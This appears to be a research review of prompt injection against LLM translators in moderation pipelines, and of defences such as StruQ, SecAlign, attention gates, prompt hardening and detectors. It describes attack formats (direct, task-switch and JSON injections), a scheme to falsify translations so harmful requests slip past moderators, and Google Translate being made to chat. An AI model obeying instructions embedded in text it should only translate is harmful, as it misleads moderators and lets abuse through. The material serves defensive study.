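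Chatbot users often paste in an article and ask something about it. If a moderation pipeline uses a general-purpose LLM to translate such a message, the moderator could receive an answer instead of a translation, even in ordinary use. However, the models in this study are now old, and they translated out of English, whereas moderation pipelines usually translate into it.

A model can fail to translate for reasons other than obeying the text. *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025) found that QwQ, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, often explained a source sentence instead of translating it, even though nothing in the text had asked for an explanation.

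### When the operator and the text disagree

Developers of chat models try to mark who wrote each part of the input. They put the operator's instructions in a *system message* and the user's text in a *user message*, separated by special tokens. The model still receives one sequence, but developers can train it to rank instructions by source. In this *instruction hierarchy*, system messages outrank user messages, which outrank the output of tools such as web searches.

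*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 13 models followed the instruction hierarchy in nine tasks, including translation into Spanish. For the translation task, the system message asked the model to translate whatever the user sent, and in the conflict version the user message also contained an instruction to solve a maths problem. For comparison, the researchers put the translation request and the text in a single message with no conflicting instruction.

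| Model | Translation score, no conflict | Translation score, conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 72B | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.4 | 31.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 76.9 | 29.7 |
| Mistral Large | 78.5 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.0 | 15.2 |

The six models translated ordinary text about equally well but differed widely when the text contained instructions that conflicted with the translation request, so a developer can't infer a model's resistance to injection from its translation quality. The scores measure how well the output fulfils the translation request, not how often attacks succeed. A score can halve because half of the outputs are wrong or because every output is partly wrong.

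Zhang and colleagues also sorted the errors by type, for a group of three tasks that includes translation. In 61% of the failures, the model followed only the conflicting instruction. In 9% it did both tasks, and in 10% it blended them, for instance by listing a text's verbs in Spanish. In another 18%, the conflicting instruction distracted the model from part of its real task. A moderator can still read the message if the translator does both tasks, but may not see it if the translator does only the injected one.

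Wording made a large difference, even though the hierarchy is supposed to depend only on the source of an instruction. Each instruction had a plain version and a strict version that demanded the model do nothing else. The average translation score was 28.3 when both the system message and the conflicting instruction were plain, 50.6 when only the system message was strict, 24.5 when both were strict, and 10.4 when only the conflicting instruction was strict. An operator who writes a firmer prompt may therefore gain little against an attacker who does the same.

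The position of the conflicting text also seems to matter. In a separate task about output format, the average score was 59.5 when the conflicting material came earlier in the conversation and 17.7 when the latest message also contained a conflict. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers usually train models to follow the most recent instruction, because users change their requests. In a typical translation prompt, the source text comes last, so any instruction in it is the most recent one.

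But recency can't be the whole explanation. When *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* moved the translation instruction to after the text, Llama 3.1 70B correctly translated only 8% of the coding requests, down from 82%.

### The 2024 test on 817 questions

Sun and Miceli-Barone's earlier test, published in March 2024, used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection meant to test whether models answer truthfully. The researchers used the questions in English, German, French, Romanian and Russian, removed bad translations by hand, and wrote the injected instruction in the same language as the question.

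The test covered six model families, all now outdated: T5, GPT-3, Llama 2, and versions of each trained to follow instructions (FLAN-T5, InstructGPT and Llama 2-chat). The models ranged from 61 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy was the share of outputs that ended in a question mark.

| Direction | Accuracy, clean text | Accuracy, injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.904 | 0.629 |
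| French to English | 0.926 | 0.734 |
| English to German | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| English to French | 0.739 | 0.545 |

The injected instruction lowered average accuracy by 19 to 28 percentage points in these four directions. Accuracy was also much lower when the source text was English. Sun and Miceli-Barone think this is because the models had seen far more English than any other language in training, which made an English question more distracting.

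However, English to German trailed German to English by 17 points even on clean text, compared with 14 points with the injected instruction. English questions made the models more likely to answer in general, rather than more likely to obey an injected instruction. The averages also cover different sets of models, since the researchers tested the T5 and FLAN-T5 models only on translation from English.

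#### Model size

The study's main question was whether larger models resist better. The results were mixed:

- **GPT-3 and InstructGPT** did best at middle sizes when translating from English into German or French under attack, and much worse at the largest size. Two later models of that same largest size, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, reversed the decline.
- **Llama 2** got steadily worse with size when the prompt contained no example translation.
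- **Llama 2-chat** did worst at its middle size.
- **T5 and FLAN-T5** showed no clear trend.

One plausible explanation is that a very small model doesn't understand the injected instruction well enough to follow it, a larger model understands and obeys it, and a still larger or better-trained model can also work out which instruction it should follow. Performance would then decline and later recover as models grow, but no single family in the study clearly shows the whole pattern. In the IHEval tests a year later, larger models handled conflicting instructions better overall, but in most families their scores dropped more when a conflict was introduced.

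#### One example in the prompt

Adding a single example translation to the prompt stopped Llama 2's performance from declining as model size increased, and brought its accuracy on clean text close to perfect. Llama 2 is a *base model*, which continues text and was not trained as a chatbot, so the example probably helped by showing it the pattern to continue.

Adding an example to the prompt did not help every model. On clean text, Llama 2-chat did worse with an example than without one, and the researchers suspect that its training to follow instructions had interfered with its ability to learn from examples. The general-purpose LLMs in the later WMT test had four example translations in their prompts and still answered nearly half of the questions under the direct attack.

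### The WMT 2024 test suite

For the WMT 2024 competition, Miceli-Barone and Sun extended the test to 11 language pairs and to the systems that teams and companies had entered, as well as to nine general-purpose LLMs. They used five attack formats:

- **Direct:** the same attack as in the earlier test.
- **Task switch:** the text opens with a sentence and its finished translation, so that the translation job looks complete. A new instruction and the question follow.
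- **Task switch with example:** the text also includes a sample question with its answer.
- **Two JSON versions:** these present each kind of task switch in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, in case the translation system wraps its input in the same format.

GPT-4o mini then labelled each output as a translation, an answer or something else. The table gives the percentage it labelled as answers.

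| Attack | General-purpose LLMs | Translation-tuned LLMs | Other team systems | Online services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Direct | 46 | 26 | 22 | 14 |
| Task switch | 39 | 31 | 30 | 32 |
| Task switch with example | 36 | 27 | 23 | 28 |
| Task switch, JSON | 13 | 10 | 13 | 6 |
| Task switch with example, JSON | 22 | 10 | 14 | 6 |

The "other" column is a poor guide to dedicated translation models because it mixes conventional designs with unknown ones, and several systems in the column translated badly even without an attack. The English-to-Icelandic system from a team called AMI is a better example. It has the conventional encoder-decoder design, in which one part processes the source and another writes the translation. Under the direct attack, GPT-4o mini labelled 99.9% of the AMI system's outputs as translations.

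Despite the low figures for JSON, the systems often failed to translate. With the example included, general-purpose LLMs translated 47% of the time, and 31% of their outputs were neither translations nor answers. GPT-4 translated 3% of the English-to-Russian items in this format and answered 2%. Nearly all of its outputs were in a language other than Russian.

Averages by type also hide large differences between models, and between languages for the same model. The next table gives the percentage of outputs labelled as answers under the direct attack, for translation from English into three languages.

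| System | Russian | German | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 100.0 | 97.4 | 99.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.3 | 14.3 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4 | 78.5 | 20.1 | 58.8 |
| Command R+ | 35.4 | 44.8 | 60.5 |
| Aya 23 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 16.0 |
| Tower 70B (translation-tuned) | 32.9 | under 1 | 3.7 |

When asked to translate English questions into German, Llama 3 70B answered one in seven of them. It answered almost all of them when the target language was Icelandic, even though the questions and the instruction were the same. A developer who tests a translator in one language therefore can't assume that the result holds in another.

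Systems that translated clean text better also tended to resist attacks better, but the link was weak. Clean BLEU scores accounted for about 14% of the variation in attack success between systems. Claude 3 had the highest clean BLEU score of the 21 English-to-Russian systems, but it answered every question under the direct attack.

### How far to trust the labels

Miceli-Barone and Sun warn that any of their measures can be wrong, including the labels from GPT-4o mini, and say they had no budget for human evaluation. Their detailed results show two problems with the labels.

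GPT-4o mini's labels have a high rate of false alarms in some languages. For Japanese to Chinese, it labelled roughly 30% to 40% of most systems' outputs as answers when there was no attack, even though nearly all of those outputs ended in a question mark. For English to German, the false alarms were close to zero, so the 6% baseline in the table is an average of very different rates.

The other affects the task-switch formats. One online service's Russian translations of the version with an example scored 85 out of 100 on BLEU against a reference that faithfully translates the whole text, including the attack, and almost every output ended in a question mark. Yet GPT-4o mini labelled 74% of these outputs as answers and none as translations. The attack text contains a question with its answer, so a faithful translation also contains an answer, which probably caused the mislabelling. The online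 services' rates of 32% and 28% for the two plain task switches are therefore likely to be much too high.

The direct attack contains no such sample answer, and its results are easier to check. The table compares the labels with the simpler question-mark measure.

| Type of system | Labelled as answers, direct attack | No final question mark, direct attack | No final question mark, clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
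| General-purpose LLMs | 46% | 38% | 2% |
| Translation-tuned LLMs | 26% | 5% | 2% |
| Online services | 14% | 6% | 0% |

By both measures, general-purpose LLMs obey much more often than the other two types. Translation-tuned LLMs look moderately vulnerable by one measure and nearly immune by the other. Checking for a question mark can miss real failures, so the true rate is probably between 5% and 26%.

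### From answers to harmless substitutes

To attack a moderation pipeline, someone needs the translator to write something harmless. This could work more or less often than translators answer questions instead of translating them.

Testing with questions could overstate how often models obey injected instructions, because LLMs tend to answer questions even without being told to. In the distraction tests described above, they failed on most passages that ended in a question, though the passages contained no injected instruction. An instruction to write an unrelated sentence about dog food would not benefit from this tendency.

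The measured rates could understate how often translation models obey the text they are asked to translate, because the tests used a few fixed attack texts for every system. Miceli-Barone and Sun also used only one line of text and one attempt per item. A real attacker can try many wordings, and the IHEval results suggest that wording alone can change the outcome greatly.

A test for false translations would also need different measures, ones that compare meanings. If a translator turned a question about poisoning a dog into one about dog food, a measure that checks whether the output ends in a question mark would count the translation as a success.

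Another gap is that none of the 11 language pairs in the WMT 2024 suite has English as the target. Sun and Miceli-Barone did test translation into English, and the models failed less often in that direction. This is mildly encouraging for moderation pipelines, but those models date from 2023 or earlier.

### Newer models

Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) ran the most recent test with a translation task, reported in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*. They gave 13 models conflicting instructions from sources of different rank, in six languages. In one of four kinds of conflict, the higher-ranking instruction was to translate a passage and the lower-ranking one was to answer a question about it. The other three concerned the output format, the model's persona, and an access code the model should require before granting entry.

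Their measure is the hierarchy compliance rate:

HCR = score with the conflict ÷ score without it

A model that normally scores 80 on a task, but 40 when a lower-ranking instruction contradicts the task, has an HCR of 50%. Dividing by the normal score separates the effect of the conflict from the model's ability at the task. The table gives the range of HCRs for six models as the language of the higher-ranking instruction varied.

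| Model | HCR |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96–98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 84–92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56–71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47–55% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31–41% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20–25% |

These figures average all four kinds of conflict, so they are not translation results. They do suggest that LLMs need not obey the wrong instruction, since GPT-5 kept almost all of its normal performance. Newer models are not always better, though. Qwen3 30B came out a year after Llama 3.1 70B and did much worse, although it is also smaller. The conflicting instructions were also simple contradictions, so a high score does not guarantee resistance to an attacker who adapts.

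Translation researchers have done less to follow up on their own test. The six test suites published with the WMT 2025 competition covered gender bias, legal text, informal internet language, two kinds of specialist terminology and English-to-Russian grammar, but not prompt injection.

### The language of the instruction

The attacker can write the injected instruction in the language of the message, in English, or in something else. The evidence conflicts on which works best.

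Two of the WMT 2024 language pairs, Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese, allow a comparison. Miceli-Barone and Sun ran each attack with the whole input in the expected source language and again with the whole input in English. Under the direct attack, general-purpose LLMs answered 23 percentage points *less* often when the input was English. Most of that came from Czech to Ukrainian:

| Model | Answers, English input | Answers, Czech input |
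|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 84% |
| Command R+ | 5% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 44% |
| Aya 23 | 4% | 40% |
| Claude 3 | 52% | 53% |

The question marks support the labels here. With English input, 99% of Llama 3 70B's outputs ended in one, against 27% with Czech input.

Translation-tuned LLMs and online services instead answered more often when the input was English, by 16 and 17 points respectively in the published averages. That increase came entirely from Japanese-to-Chinese translation, where the labels are least reliable. In Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, both types of system answered slightly less often when the input was English. Miceli-Barone and Sun conclude that English attacks lower performance, particularly for commercial systems. The detailed results support this mainly for the task-switch formats, where online services often produced text in the wrong language.

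Moon and colleagues found that instructions in English were harder to override. In four of the six models they report in detail, a lower-ranking instruction did the most damage when it was in English. Another of the six, GPT-5, varied too little between languages to be informative. Twelve of the 13 models also kept to the hierarchy slightly better when the two instructions were in different languages, by an average of 3 points, perhaps because the change of language helps a model tell the instructions apart.

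Both effects would make an injected instruction more effective in English when the pipeline's own prompt is also in English. With an English system message, average compliance was 45.9% when the user's conflicting instruction was in English and 52.4% when it was in Hindi.

The two studies may disagree because the Czech comparison also put the question in English, so the translator received a text entirely in a language it did not expect, while Moon and colleagues changed only the language of the instructions. Their design is closer to a real attack, in which the harmful request stays in Nepali and only the sentence aimed at the translator might be in English. Changing the language had an effect of 6.5 points in their study, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70 points, so the choice of model matters far more than the language an attacker picks.

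### Google Translate in February 2026

The online services in the WMT 2024 suite were anonymous, so readers cannot tell from the results which companies' systems resisted best. At least one large service, Google Translate, has changed its technology since then. According to The Decoder, it moved to Gemini in December 2025, and the exact model is not public.

A Tumblr user called Argumate was the first to make Translate answer questions. The LessWrong post describes repeating the experiments on 7 February 2026 in a desktop browser, with a connection routed through Chicago. Argumate's results all held up, except that Translate refused to answer a question about Google's founders. One user informally estimated that asking Translate whether it was conscious worked about half of the time. The Decoder reported that another user had obtained dangerous content with the same technique.

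Other people could not reproduce the behaviour consistently. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one reader found that it worked only with automatic language detection on, and another could not get it to work with detection on or off on 10 February. Several reported that it failed on phones. One reader estimated, from other people's reports and tests on a few devices, that it worked in about half of desktop attempts and no mobile ones.

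The most likely explanation is that Google was running more than one translation model. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (9 February 2026) traced the behaviour to a new Advanced mode and reported that switching back to Classic mode avoided it. The next day, a LessWrong reader saw the Advanced option labelled as built with Gemini. If this explanation is right, whether Google Translate obeyed a given text depended on which model handled it, which fits the difference between general-purpose LLMs and older systems in the WMT results. However, nobody ran a controlled comparison of the two modes.

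The undated hi-tech.ua article *Google Translate has a chatbot mode powered by artificial intelligence* reported that Google had not officially commented. The LessWrong author considered reporting the flaw to Google but did not, because Google excludes prompt injection from its reward programme for AI bugs. The failed attempts on 10 February do not show that Google had fixed the flaw, since some users may have been getting a different model.

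Most developers who use a commercial translation service don't control the model behind it. The supplier can replace a translator that ignores instructions with one that follows them, and the developer's code will keep working. The reports all concern Google's public website and app, so they don't show whether the paid service that a pipeline would call behaved the same way. A developer would have to test that service directly, and test it again whenever the supplier changes the model.

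## Can the translator be kept from following instructions in the text?

The surest way to stop a translator from following instructions in the text is to use a dedicated translation model, which doesn't take instructions. Developers who want an LLM's better translations can use less reliable methods: tuning a model for translation alone, translating each message in pieces, training the model to treat the source text as data, or writing a stronger prompt and screening messages for injections. These all make the translator less likely to follow injected instructions, but they usually reduce translation quality or control over the translator.

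None of the LLM options comes with a guarantee. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same space, as ordinary LLMs do, unless the architecture enforces a separation. The proof doesn't rule out a very low failure rate, so the measured rates still matter.

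### A model that takes no instructions

A dedicated translation model, such as X-Guard's mBART-50, offers the strongest available protection against instructions in the text. In the WMT 2024 tests, one conventional translation system almost never answered a question it should have translated.

The drawback is lower translation quality, especially on the informal writing that moderators often deal with. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* compared NLLB-200 with three LLMs on four collections of social media posts, using COMET, a neural metric that compares a translation with a human reference. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, both general-purpose LLMs, beat NLLB-200 on three of the four. NLLB-200 led by up to 10 points on the other, a set of French tweets. Many of the tweets began with a list of usernames, and NLLB-200 scored higher because it mostly kept them while the LLMs dropped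 them. Keeping them could help a moderator, because a username may identify the target of abuse.

Dedicated models also mistranslate, as X-Guard's losses outside English suggest. Compared with an LLM, they produce fewer translations falsified by injected instructions but probably more accidental errors. The better choice depends on how many users attempt injection and how badly the dedicated model handles the languages involved. For French or German, the dedicated model is fairly clearly better. For a language in which it produces barely usable English, an LLM may let through fewer harmful messages overall, even if it sometimes follows an injected instruction.

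### An LLM tuned only to translate

Tuning an LLM on translation data makes it behave somewhat more like a dedicated translation model. The social media study also tested Tower-7B, a translation-tuned LLM, with prompts that contained twelve guidelines covering matters such as spelling, hashtags and profanity. The guidelines raised Tower-7B's COMET score by at most 0.6 points, and the wording of its translations hardly changed from one set of guidelines to another. The same kind of guidelines raised Gemma's score by up to 9 points on one collection. Llama 3.1 8B refused more requests when the prompt included the guidelines.

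The prompt has little effect on Tower-7B, so an operator would have little success giving it legitimate instructions, such as to preserve profanity. Gemma tended to soften profanity when it had no guidelines, translating a French user's crude complaint about being woken up as "a rough awakening". With guidelines, it wrote "a shitty wake-up". A moderation pipeline needs the second version, since a translator that tones down abuse hides it from the moderator. However, the profanity guideline sometimes led Gemma to add swear words that were not in the source.

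The result is also weak evidence of safety, because a model that ignores its prompt may still follow instructions in the text, as translation-tuned LLMs sometimes did in the WMT 2024 tests.

Jatmo, a stricter approach, starts from a base model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The developer fine-tunes it on pairs of inputs and outputs for one task, with no instruction in the input. Each task then needs its own model, which is a serious drawback for most applications but not for a moderation pipeline, where the translator has only one job. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) reports that Jatmo brought attack success rates below 1%.

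A later test gave less favourable results. Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, applied the Jatmo method to three small models, using 1,500 examples of summarised product reviews. They then gave each model 144 injections, of which half were instructions to add a word to the summary and half were requests for the date.

| Model | Summary quality (ROUGE-L, 0 to 1) | Attack success rate |
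|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Jatmo | 0.29 | 10% |
| Llama 2 7B, Jatmo | 0.33 | 11% |
| Qwen 1.5 4B, Jatmo | 0.43 | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on the same data | 0.88 | 100% |

Suri and McCrae suggest that base models learn some instruction-following from the tutorials and how-to pages in their original training data. They also conclude that models which write better summaries are easier to hijack, but four models are too few to establish that. GPT-3.5 is also a poor comparison, because it had already learned to follow instructions and because it wrote the reference summaries, which inflates its quality score. The drop from 100% to between 10% and 25% is large enough to take seriously, but it was measured on summarisation, and a translator might behave differently.

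### Translating in pieces

A developer who keeps a general-purpose LLM can limit how much of the message an injected instruction affects. The system splits the message x into sentences s₁ to sₙ, sends each one to the translator in a separate call, and joins the results:

T(x) = T(s₁) + T(s₂) + … + T(sₙ)

The translator has no memory between calls. In the earlier example of the neighbour's dog, it may obey the injected sentence and produce a question about dog food, but it translates the question about poison in a separate call that doesn't include the instruction. The moderator gets both results and can block the message.

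The WMT 2024 results give a rough idea of how much splitting the text might help. Splitting would have separated the injected instruction from the question in Miceli-Barone and Sun's direct attack, and general-purpose LLMs rarely answered questions that came without the instruction. If they treat split messages the same way, splitting would remove most of that attack's effect. Splitting does not help when the instruction and the harmful request end up in the same piece, so the protection depends on where the system splits the text.

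The main drawback is that the translator loses the context of each sentence. For example, a French user might write that they are making guacamole and then ask how to crush an *avocat*, which can mean either "avocado" or "lawyer". A translator that receives only the second sentence may well choose "lawyer", and the moderator might then block a request for a recipe. The translator can also miss a threat when a word that is threatening in context has a more common harmless meaning. Languages that leave out pronouns cause similar errors, because the translator has to guess who did what to whom. Supplying the neighbouring sentences would help, but it would also put the injected instruction back into the prompt.

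Very short pieces can also cause failures. The social media study prompted the LLMs one line at a time, and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes failed to translate lines that were too short or looked incomplete, such as a hashtag alone.

Splitting also costs more, because every call repeats the prompt. With a 200-token prompt and ten 20-token sentences, a single call uses 400 input tokens, while ten calls use 2,200. The calls can run at the same time, so the delay need not grow much.

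### Training the model to separate instructions from data

Another option is to teach an LLM that instructions count only when they come from the operator. StruQ, short for structured queries, was an early version of this. It has two parts:

- **A front end** that puts the operator's prompt and the user's text into separate sections, marked with special tokens reserved for the purpose. It deletes any copies of these markers from the user's text, and repeats the deletion until none are left, since removing one can join the characters around it into another.
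- **A model** fine-tuned on inputs in this format. Half of the training examples are left as they were. In the rest, wherever the example includes data, the developers add an instruction to the data section, and the correct response is still the response to the operator's prompt.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on Llama 7B and Mistral 7B with 208 tasks and more than a dozen kinds of attack. The strongest handwritten attack worked 96% of the time on both undefended models and never on the StruQ versions. The defence also held when the injected instruction was in another language, although the training data was in English. On Llama, the attack success rate fell from 66% to 0% for instructions in Chinese and from 50% to 0% for Spanish. The rest of each input was in English, so the test only partly resembles a translator reading a Nepali message. StruQ barely changed the general quality of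 the models' answers. But it failed more than half of the time against injections that a program had optimised for each model.

#### One training objective, step by step

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced this weakness to the training objective. StruQ rewards the model for the right response but never shows it the wrong one. If x is the input with the injected instruction and y₊ is the desired response, StruQ minimises

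L = −log p(y₊ | x)

An LLM can produce an enormous number of different responses, so making one of them more likely does little to make a particular bad one less likely. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs. For a translator, the steps would be:

1. Take a training example. The instruction is to translate into English, the data is a Nepali sentence saying that the bus is late, and the correct response is "The bus is late."
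2. Take a second example at random, such as a question about dinosaurs, and add its question to the data of the first. This gives the input x.
3. Use the response to the first instruction, "The bus is late", as the desired response y₊.
4. Use the response to the second instruction, a sentence about dinosaurs, as the undesired response y₋.
5. Adjust the model so that it prefers y₊ to y₋.

No human has to label anything, because both responses are already in the data. The last step uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of it from before training started. The margin Δ measures how far training has moved the model towards the desired response and away from the undesired one:

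Δ = log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)]

The loss is then

L = −log σ(βΔ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to the margin. At the start the two models are identical, so Δ is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of "The bus is late" by 2 and lowers that of the dinosaur sentence by 18. Then Δ is 20, σ(2) is 0.88 and the loss is down to 0.13. The size of each further adjustment is proportional to 1 − σ(βΔ), which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, so training concentrates on examples that the model still gets wrong.

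The difference showed up in the probabilities. On Llama 7B, the average log-probability of the undesired response was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign. It also showed up in the success rates of the strongest optimised injections:

| Defence | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 97% |
| StruQ | 27% | 45% |
| SecAlign | 1% | 8% |

The training needed four data-centre GPUs and adds nothing to the cost of running the model, but it requires access to the model's weights. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out that developers who use a closed model through an API may find StruQ's changed interface and retraining difficult, and the same goes for SecAlign.

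Those developers depend on how well the supplier has trained the model to separate instructions from text, usually through an instruction hierarchy. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, which has such a hierarchy, a simple injection succeeded 1% of the time. Yet in the IHEval tests, conflicting instructions more than halved the same model's translation score. The two studies used different attacks and measures, but they also differed in where they placed the untrusted text. Chen and colleagues supplied it as tool output, which ranks lowest in the hierarchy, whereas IHEval used a user message. A developer who translates through an API could try passing the source text as tool output, and should measure whether it helps.

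#### Why ignoring an instruction is not enough for a translator

SecAlign's training target is flawed for translation. It teaches the model to respond as if the added text were not there, which suits an assistant answering a question about a document, but a translator should translate everything. In the example above, the desired response is "The bus is late", but a faithful translation would also include the question about dinosaurs, in English.

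Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*. They inserted questions into texts and gave models four tasks in which the inserted question should affect the output: translating out of English, editing, listing names and counting them. *Security* is the share of outputs in which the model did not answer the question. *Fidelity* is the share in which it did not omit the question. The figures below cover all four tasks, and translation makes up about a quarter of the 1,168 items.

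| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 61.6% | 89.9% |

SecAlign almost eliminated obedience to injected instructions, but the defended models left the injected question out of the translation in more than a quarter of cases. None of the 48 configurations scored high on both security and fidelity. Letting models reason longer before answering raised security by an average of 12.6 points at the highest setting and left fidelity about the same. An ordinary attack success rate doesn't detect omissions, because skipping an injected question and translating it count as equally safe.

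If a translator drops only the injected instruction, the moderator still receives the harmful request and can block it. But the request is usually a question or a command too, so a translator that has learned to skip instructions in its source text might skip "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" and translate the polite sentences around it. The defence would then hide harmful requests even in messages that contain no injection. Hermon and colleagues put their questions inside other text, so their figures don't show what happens when the question is the whole message.

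Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that models trained with SecAlign sometimes returned nothing when a user's request came at the end of the input. In training, the injected instruction had almost always come last, so the models had learned to ignore the last instruction, whoever wrote it. Moving about half of the injections to the start of the data raised the share of tasks that a 70-billion-parameter model completed on AgentDojo, a test of AI agents, from 15.5% to 84.5%. Having the model write its own training responses preserved its usual style and further improved its results.

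For a translator, the more direct fix would be to make the desired response, y₊, a translation of the whole text, including the injected instruction. The same objective would then reward the model for translating instructions and penalise it for obeying them. The training data would be easy to make, since a dedicated translation model could supply the translations.

#### Attention gates

A newer method changes much less of the model. An LLM contains many *attention heads*, small components that each set how much weight every earlier token gets when the model produces the next one. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each head a set of gates, one of which multiplies the weight of untrusted tokens by a learned number between 0 and 1. If a head would give equal weight to the operator's prompt and the user's text, a gate of 0.1 cuts the text's share from 50% to 0.1/1.1,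 or about 9%. Training can lower this gate in heads involved in following instructions and leave it near 1 in heads that carry the text's meaning. A translator would need this flexibility because it has to read all of the source.

The method trains 46,080 parameters in Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 349 million for SecAlign, and damages the model's other abilities less. On a set of hard exam questions with five worked examples in the prompt, the original model scored 56%, the gated one 55% and the SecAlign one 16%. This matters for translation because developers often put example translations in the prompt. However, *Meta-SecAlign* reports almost no loss on the same exam, with 67.6% against 67.7% for the undefended model. The undefended model's scores also differ between the two papers, so the two groups probably set up the test differently. Developers would have to check the effect with their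 own prompts.

### Hardening the prompt

The weakest form of isolation changes only the prompt. It adds a few tokens to each message and works with any LLM. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and warnings useful engineering practices that "do not create a hard security boundary".

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, measured how much such practices help. They tested six open models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on translation into Chinese and three other tasks. They used six prompts that add one protection at a time. The injected instructions were to output a fixed string instead of the answer. Many of the strings were harmless phrases, such as film quotations, so the test is closer to a false translation than the earlier tests in which models answered questions.

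The table shows how often Qwen3 32B obeyed, calculated from the number of attacks out of 500 that it resisted.

| Prompt | Translation | Sentiment | Summary | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: task and text in one user message | 88.6% | 91.6% | 99.8% | 52.4% |
| L1: task moved to the system message | 92.4% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 48.2% |
| L2: tags around the text | 71.8% | 68.6% | 98.0% | 16.0% |
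| L3: a label after the text where the output should start | 58.8% | 75.8% | 73.4% | 28.6% |
| L4: task repeated after the text | 37.4% | 5.0% | 26.8% | 10.0% |
| L5: warning not to follow instructions in the text | 38.0% | 0.2% | 6.2% | 3.6% |

Hardening the prompt more than halved the failure rate for translation, but the rate remained far higher than for the other tasks. Moving the task to the system message did not help. Repeating the task after the text produced the largest improvement, which fits the finding that models tend to follow the most recent instruction. An explicit warning to treat everything inside the tags as literal text nearly eliminated the remaining failures in sentiment classification but made no difference to translation.

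Translation was also the least robust task across all six models. Qin and colleagues score each combination of prompt and model for robustness, which is roughly the share of attacks the model resists. The average score for translation rose from 0.265 with the plainest prompt to 0.487 with the strongest, while the score for reading comprehension rose from 0.622 to 0.831. They suggest that a model asked to transform its input faithfully is more likely to act on instructions in that input.

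The scoring may explain part of the gap. About a fifth of the target strings are codes or error messages, which a faithful Chinese translation might copy unchanged. If the automatic check counted those copies as following the injected instruction, it would overstate the rates for translation. That would not account for all of the 38% or explain why the warning failed to help.

Hardening the prompt helped larger models more. Averaged over the four tasks, Qwen3 32B's robustness score rose from 0.206 to 0.837, while Qwen3 0.6B's rose only from 0.420 to 0.516. The larger model was better than the smaller one at following the injected instruction when the prompt was weak, and at following the operator's instruction when it was strong.

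### Screening messages for injections

A developer can also look for injected instructions before relying on the translation. BASIS itself is a detector that works from the translator's attention. As the model finishes reading the prompt, before it writes anything, BASIS records how much attention the last token gives to the operator's instruction and to the data. For attention head h in layer l, the *attention competition ratio* is

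ρ(l,h) = I / (I + D + ε)

where I is the attention on the instruction, D is the attention on the data, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a head gives 30% of its attention to the instruction, 10% to the data and the rest to formatting tokens, the ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If an injected instruction draws attention to the data and reverses those shares, the ratio falls to 0.25.

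Two simple classifiers, called *probes*, use the ratios from all of the heads. Each calculates a weighted sum and converts it into a probability:

- **The existence probe** estimates whether the text contains an injected instruction. Qin and colleagues train it on clean and attacked texts.
- **The breach probe** estimates whether the model will obey. They train it only on attacked texts, labelled by what the model actually did.

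The full system rejects a message only if both probabilities are above their thresholds. The aim is to avoid rejecting messages whose injections the model would have resisted anyway.

Predicting whether the model would obey an attack was harder for translation than for the other tasks. With the strongest prompt, Qwen3 32B obeyed 38% of the attacks, and 10% of all attacks still succeeded against the full system. The system also rejected 38% of the attacks that the model would have resisted. The existence probe alone did much better at its own task of detecting whether an attack was present. The table compares its results on the translation task with those of three detectors that read only the text.

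| Detector | Clean texts flagged | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI, a small classifier | 0.8% | 23.8% |
| An LLM asked to detect injections | 0.2% | 6.0% |
| BASIS existence probe, range over six models | 0.0–0.1% | 0.0–0.5% |

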